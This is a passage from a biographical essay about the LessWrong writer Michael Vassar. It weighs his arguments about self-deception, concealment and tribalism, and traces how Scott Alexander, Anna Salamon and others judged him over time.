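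Abram Demski, like Vassar a LessWrong writer, advised readers to experiment with dropping the imaginary impartial judge whom many people try to convince when they argue or think. He believed that this judge leads people to look for acceptable reasons and overlook their real ones. Vassar replied that the average person who took this advice would gradually stop asking whether something is true and start asking "is this what power wants me to say". He thought that people who work together constructively need common standards, which the judge seems to supply.

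Demski agreed that the judge helps groups coordinate, but said in his reply to michael_vassar2 that it does so by managing how justifiable a person looks to others. He had sometimes gone without it, once for a week, and expected that people who got rid of it would bend their thoughts less toward social consensus. Still, he did not think Vassar's hypothesis was absurd. In a note added to the post, he said that Vassar's warning that people might lose mathematical ability had at first made him doubt his advice. He wrote that his experience of making mathematical progress had brought him back to it.

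Both of them relied only on personal experience and argument. They could both be right about different people, since a judge modelled on what others will accept is only as reliable as their standards. A mathematician would benefit from such a judge if colleagues accept only valid proofs, but it would harm a manager whose colleagues accept only good news.

### Groups that gain from concealment

Vassar's most sweeping claim is that some constituencies have long worked unopposed against accurate shared information. To support it, he argues that competition in the creation of knowledge replaces necessary work with "highly optimized forms of fraud". He writes that nobody wants judges or generals to maximize profit, and that relying on drug companies for medical innovation is not much better. He says the same of academia as it becomes more commercial and competitive. He infers that somebody wants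 these bad incentives, since nobody is confused about them.

Some groups do fit this description. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". But bad incentives can also survive when nobody wants them. Researchers might all prefer to publish fewer and better papers, but go on publishing too much because the first to cut back would lose her job to someone with more papers.

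The word "unopposed" is also wrong, at least in medicine, where reformers have pushed researchers to state in advance what a trial will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, but the reform very likely had some effect.

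In another thread Vassar went further, suggesting that a whole society might deny evidence of a coming catastrophe. The consensus, he wrote, would be that it was "fake news", and experts who denied the data would rise to the top of their professions. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, would match the consensus because there is "no downside to being wrong" if the world ends and nobody can collect.

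Daniel Filan replied that the information should show up in market interest rates, since someone who makes a six-year loan can lose a lot by being wrong about an apocalypse. Suppose a lender normally accepts 2 percent a year, and then comes to believe that each year brings a 10 percent chance of the world ending. To expect the same return, the lender needs a rate *r* such that:

0.90 × (1 + *r*) = 1.02

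That gives a rate of about 13 percent. If many lenders thought this way, anyone could see it in the price of loans, whatever the experts said in public.

Filan's test would work only if many lenders thought this way. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a post about whether interest rates reveal when investors expect AI to transform the world, includes an argument that applies here. An investor who foresees the end cannot get rich by betting on it, because the bet ties up money until money is worthless. It makes more sense to spend more now, but tens of millions of people would have to do so before rates moved. A great many people would therefore have to privately stop believing the consensus before the test worked. Vassar, apparently answering Filan, called this a "good point" and said that much depends on how many investors in debt care about "fundamentals" and how many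 are speculating. A lender who plans to hold a loan for six years has to care whether the world will still be there, whereas a speculator who plans to sell it next month only has to guess what the next buyer will think.

Vassar's comments on tribalism explain why a group might resist the truth even without a secret to protect. Sotala (2017), in *Anti-tribalism and positive mental health as high-value cause areas*, defined tribalism as judging arguments mainly by who makes them and which group they seem to support. He thought that people become more tribal when they feel threatened, so making them happier and more resilient might reduce tribalism. Vassar objected that tribalism is sometimes advantageous. When it deprives a group of the benefits of trade, reality will reduce it, but when a coalition can use it to capture resources, people who are healthier in a biological sense will be more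 tribal. He recommended helping less tribal people to understand tribalism so that they could defend themselves.

This is a good objection to Sotala's remedy, but Vassar overstates it when he says that evolution would have removed tribalism if it were unhealthy. A trait that helped small bands survive may do harm in a country of millions, as a taste for sugar does now. Another commenter complained that everyone in the discussion seemed to see tribalism as a fault in other people. Vassar's division of society into constituencies for and against accurate information has the same weakness, since few people would say they were against it.

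### From individual motives to group interests

Vassar's early comments mostly ask why an individual, such as a liar, a nerd or a reader of self-help, would misjudge or mislead, while his later ones ask who gains when a whole group cannot reason openly. His view of academia also seems to have become more negative. He once wrote that disciplines in which everyone is "completely full of it" are extremely rare, but in the later comment he describes competition replacing research with fraud. The two claims are compatible, since honest people can work under bad incentives, but their emphasis is very different.

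The evidence that Vassar really changed his mind is only moderate. He was usually replying to other people's posts, so his subjects partly reflect what they were discussing. The two groups of comments are also about eight years apart and do not show when or why his emphasis changed. One LessWrong user later described Vassar's circle as believing that the kinds of discussion elites consider civilized work by "obscuring and suppressing information". This fits Vassar's later comments, but it is someone else's summary. Such a belief might also explain why he told Frank that the skills of argument and reason had been "wiped out", though he does not make that connection in these comments.

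Research on self-deception has found that debaters assigned a side at random come to believe in it within hours. If this is right, a company that pays people to defend its product for years will probably end up with many sincere believers. Vassar's later claim that some groups work against accurate information may then be right, but he may be wrong that nobody is confused.

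## How readers and listeners judged him

Vassar wrote little, so his reputation depends heavily on what he was like to talk to. The same kind of conversation could impress some listeners and exhaust others, and some people changed their minds about him more than once.

### How his ideas spread

In October 2010, LessWrong readers held a meetup with Vassar in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but nobody seems to have published an account of the discussion. In the spring of 2013, Scott Alexander announced on LessWrong that Vassar was touring Europe and wanted to meet readers. Vassar would visit Berlin, Estonia, London, Oslo and Nice between 25 April and 26 May, and he hoped to talk about the Singularity, MetaMed and how to do the most good with charitable giving.

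In *London Special Guests* (2013), kerspoon invited people to a pub in Holborn, London, on 11 May to meet Vassar, Jaan Tallinn and Cat Lavigne, an instructor at CFAR. Afterwards kerspoon, who had not heard the whole discussion, listed some of the points raised without endorsing them. The only one clearly connected with Vassar is that all the guests talked about creating a movement of smart, dedicated people. Somebody also recommended that programmers find part-time freelance work online, so that they could afford to quit a job or threaten to leave. This resembles the career advice Vassar gave the actuary at the CFAR party, but anyone at the pub could have said it.

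The list is better evidence of how such an evening could affect a listener. kerspoon went home with "a few things I will do". kerspoon had also followed an idea through, whoever first suggested it, and realised that a freelance rate could settle other decisions, such as whether to hire a cleaner. Someone who can always earn £25 an hour by programming, and would otherwise spend that hour cleaning, gains £15 by paying a cleaner £10.

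The podcast *Preference Falsification and Postmodernism* (Greenberg, 2021) records Vassar's own words rather than a note-taker's account of them. He and Greenberg discussed how often people misstate what they want, whether disagreements come from mistakes or from conflicting interests, and why it is useful to understand postmodernism. His later comments cover similar subjects.

Some LessWrong users call the people he has influenced "Vassarites", though two people familiar with the circle say there is no formal group. One of them says that, as far as they have heard, Vassar has no authority in the circle beyond his reputation and his ability to persuade individuals.

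### Early praise

Will Newsome wrote in 2010 that Vassar and Yudkowsky both seemed formidable, Vassar especially in live conversation, where he could jump from one concept to another "without being penalized for not having a strong thesis". Newsome thought Yudkowsky had achieved something similar in writing by laying the groundwork first, so that he did not have to explain everything each time.

Newsome meant this as praise, but it also describes a way of talking that makes mistakes hard to catch. Suppose a speaker goes from hospital bills to Roman law to the behaviour of crows in ten minutes. A listener can only find out whether he has a well-connected picture of all three or just knows a few striking facts about each by making him stay on one of them. Another LessWrong user later wrote that Vassar stood out more for breadth than depth, and that it was hard to tell which of his ideas were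 original because he rarely wrote anything down.

The other early compliment came from outside LessWrong. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky said he was interested in the community around the Singularity Institute partly because many people in it thought critically and analytically about how to do as much good as possible. He named Vassar as one of them. Karnofsky had talked to Vassar as well as reading about the community, but he mentioned him only briefly, in a sentence about the whole community.

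In the same post, Karnofsky said that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. He thought the risks of AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion. But in the comments he said it bothered him that most arguments for focusing on threats to humanity's survival would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved. In January 2012, as Vassar's presidency was ending, Karnofsky wrote that he had looked into the institute further and still held the same position. He evidently respected the way Vassar thought but was not convinced that Vassar's organisation would achieve anything.

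### The Harper's portrait and the problem of clarity

Frank first met Vassar in June 2013, in the lobby of a New York conference on human immortality. Vassar asked him what he thought of a talk and went straight on to what Frank calls "a theory of everything". Frank writes that his brain hurt and he went home. But Vassar "had spoken like no one I had ever met", so Frank went looking for him the next morning.

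This time Vassar told him that several countdowns were running at once. He said postmodern ideas were undermining civilisation, while modernist ones might destroy the environment or lead to nuclear war. A modernist civilisation that learned to criticise itself fully might also create an AI it could not control. Vassar said he was trying to disentangle all this. Frank's article does not record Vassar explaining which ideas he counted as postmodern or how they do their damage, and a listener would need to know both to judge even the first countdown.

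The two men also misunderstood each other. After the CFAR workshop, Frank gently challenged Vassar's elitism. Vassar replied that it was unfortunate that the only people who still possessed "our cultural heritage" were "extremely unappealing to most of the population". Vassar was answering a complaint about image that Frank had not made. Frank thought that rationalism was itself a failure of imagination, but he does not report telling Vassar so.

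When Frank's article came out in January 2015, LessWrong readers discussed it at length. One said that Vassar tends to monologue, and that much of what he says sounds crazy at first, as if he were throwing out ideas to see which would stick. This reader usually found such people annoying but found Vassar fascinating, and thought Frank had too. Another found it "inevitable if disappointing" that Vassar was the community's public face. The same reader felt that Frank had made Vassar a little funnier by describing his clothes, and that he had done this to nobody else, though Frank also mentions one man's Bitcoin T-shirt and another's socks and sandals.

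Several readers worried that the public would remember the odd people and forget the arguments. Frank joined the discussion and said that things he had first found weird seemed more normal only after months of exposure, which few Harper's subscribers were likely to have.

Vassar's writing could be just as hard to follow. Under one of his later posts, probably *Clueless World vs. Loser World*, he asked for help making that post and the next ones clearer. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on michael_vassar2's page that the core point was valuable but that the post assumed far too much knowledge of concepts and terms. He was confident he had understood it, but only with "a lot of unfair advantages" and some reflection. He added that most writers need to cut, but that this post should have been about twice as long. The first of Vassar's main posts had similar problems.

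Vassar remarked early on, as michael_vassar, that most of a large group would fail to "get it" whatever he did. Mowshowitz's diagnosis is more hopeful, since a writer can define his terms and spell out his reasoning. Vassar did not always think that wider audiences were out of reach. In another early comment, he said that the writing on Overcoming Bias badly needed someone to translate it. It probably helped him in conversation that friends could interrupt to ask what a word meant, whereas a reader who gets stuck early usually stops reading.

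### "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out"

Scott Alexander's February 2019 post "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out" became the setting for the fullest public argument about whether Vassar was worth listening to. Alexander imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses on demand, half of them false and the other half as important as relativity. He says the box would be the most valuable object in the world, because testing ideas is much easier than having them, and guesses that this would still be true if only one in a hundred were right.

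Alexander thinks original people can produce both excellent and terrible ideas. Isaac Newton discovered gravity and also spent years looking for codes in the Bible, and Alexander believes both came from an unusual sensitivity to patterns. Physicists could use the first and ignore the second. Alexander therefore advises readers to judge thinkers by their best ideas. He thinks one excellent idea is enough to make someone worth reading, and that readers shouldn't dismiss anyone over a single terrible one. He grants that if someone's first ninety-nine ideas were stupid, people should be more suspicious of the hundredth.

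Several commenters thought he had underestimated how much work testing takes. One had spent tens of hours checking a single scholar's work, in an area close to the commenter's own specialty. Another had decided to ignore Vassar after their first conversation. By this commenter's account, Vassar had said that MetaMed was the only working healthcare system in the world, so nobody should praise Swiss healthcare. If he did say that, he was wrong, since Swiss hospitals successfully treat injuries such as broken legs. The commenter suggested that people like Vassar deserve close attention only from a few "angel investors", people who back many risky ventures and expect most to fail.

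A reader then asked what Vassar's best ideas actually were. Someone who had learned from him listed eleven, including these:

- People who are no smarter than others can succeed by being braver, because most people are too afraid of social disapproval.
- Most real productivity comes from fiddling with something fascinating, even if it does not look important at the time.
- Science was more efficient from the late nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century than it is now.
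- Two people with coherent but opposed philosophies think more alike than either does with a moderate.

The reader who had asked found many of these plausible, though some seemed obvious. On the third, the reader suggested that scientists might have made the easier discoveries first, and also wondered why nobody had written the ideas up. Another commenter suspected that they were partly lessons for one person and could not be fully understood out of context. This would help explain why Vassar's ideas lose so much when other people repeat them. For example, "be braver" is good advice for an engineer who never mentions her best designs, but not for a colleague who keeps putting his savings into restaurants that fail.

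One commenter had never had a clear sense of whether Vassar's ideas were especially good. In the commenter's view, the ideas mattered less than the effect of being around someone who thought that way, which could make people act more like agents or see the world in a new way, though the results varied a great deal.

### Anna Salamon's three judgements

Anna Salamon, the executive director of CFAR when Frank met her, used to apply Alexander's argument to Vassar. When people complained to her that Vassar made obviously fallacious arguments, she encouraged them to keep listening to him. In a comment under Alexander's post on 27 February 2019, she wrote that she now regretted this and gave two reasons.

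Salamon's first reason was that a community needs to know whose work it can rely on. Physicists can build on many results they have not checked themselves only because they roughly agree on whose claims to trust. She thought that mocking obviously bad reasoning helps a group reach such agreement. Her second reason, like some other people's objections, concerned Vassar's influence on people rather than his arguments. She thought that even listeners who only wanted new ideas could be misled, and that a group could guard against this better by sharing what it knew than each listener could alone. She still believed that honest thinkers with some mistaken ideas were worth hearing.

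Alexander mostly agreed. He said he had been thinking mainly of books, and that people are worse at filtering out bad ideas when they meet someone charismatic in person. He called Vassar a good example of someone who has some brilliant ideas and can also lead people astray.

As an invented example, suppose a thinker has a hundred new ideas, of which ten are right. A careful reader who judges each idea correctly 90 percent of the time will accept nine right ideas and nine wrong ones, so half of her new beliefs will be true. If her accuracy falls to 70 percent in a lively conversation about the same hundred ideas, she will accept seven right ones and twenty-seven wrong ones, and only about a fifth of her new beliefs will be true.

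On 28 November 2020, Salamon added a note to her 2019 comment saying she would no longer write it. A blog had just cited it again as a reason not to associate with Vassar. She left the original text in place because it had influenced several decisions in the community, and explained her new view in a reply. She did not want to "denounce" him or advise people in general to avoid him. She thought he was trying to help himself and others toward the truth, and that this could outweigh her reservations for people who felt secure and freely chose to talk to him.

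One of those reservations was that people often believed things while talking to Vassar that they no longer believed a little later. She had since heard from a trusted friend who had known him for a long time. In the long run, this friend usually returned to what she had thought during the conversation, rather than what she had thought just after it. So changing one's mind soon after talking to him does not prove that his argument was bad, though one friend's experience is not much evidence that his arguments were usually good.

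In the third version, from August 2021, Salamon apologised for her part in the community's ostracism of Vassar, which she said was unjust and had harmed both sides. She added that he had intensely criticised her and many others in the rationality and effective altruism communities in the years before her first comment. She had disliked this and was sure it had contributed to her writing the comment, though it was not her conscious reason. She thought she should have disclosed it as one would a conflict of interest. If she is right about her motives, they are an example of the self-deception that Vassar wrote about.

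Salamon had also changed her mind about how a community should protect its members. In 2019 she had thought it should caution adults against talking to certain people, but she now thought it should give them more information and let them decide. She also thought Vassar should be welcome to talk to people in these communities, even though this would cause friction. A hidden motive is a reason to give the 2019 comment less weight, but it does not refute the argument that physicists and other groups need some way of deciding whose work to build on. Anyone who now quotes the 2019 comment alone attributes to her a view she has withdrawn.

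### Recent assessments

Recent writers have said more about the ideas associated with Vassar than about Vassar himself. He was still in touch with people who argue about those ideas in August 2025, when Davis (2025), a LessWrong writer, copied him on an e-mail to the journalist Cade Metz, but copying him was not an assessment of his views.

Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published the same month, treats agency and taking ideas seriously as virtues that are dangerous in combination. A person who acts on an unusual conclusion can't rely, as conventional people can, on the experience of the many others who have already tried the same thing. The danger is greater if the conclusion came from somebody else who only seemed to have thought hard about it. Brennan does not recommend giving up either virtue, and credits rationalists with being right early about COVID-19 and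 among the first to warn about AI.

The essay draws on interviews with ten people connected to groups around the rationalist community. Its main examples are three groups that Vassar did not run, so it is relevant to the ideas but not to how he used them himself. Brennan found that groups did better when they wrote software, published papers or built things, and worse when they spent a lot of time discussing psychology and one another. Ten interviews are too few to establish this as a rule, especially as Brennan belongs to the community and knows some of the interviewees well. But quick feedback could explain the difference, since programmers can tell they have made a mistake when a program does not run.
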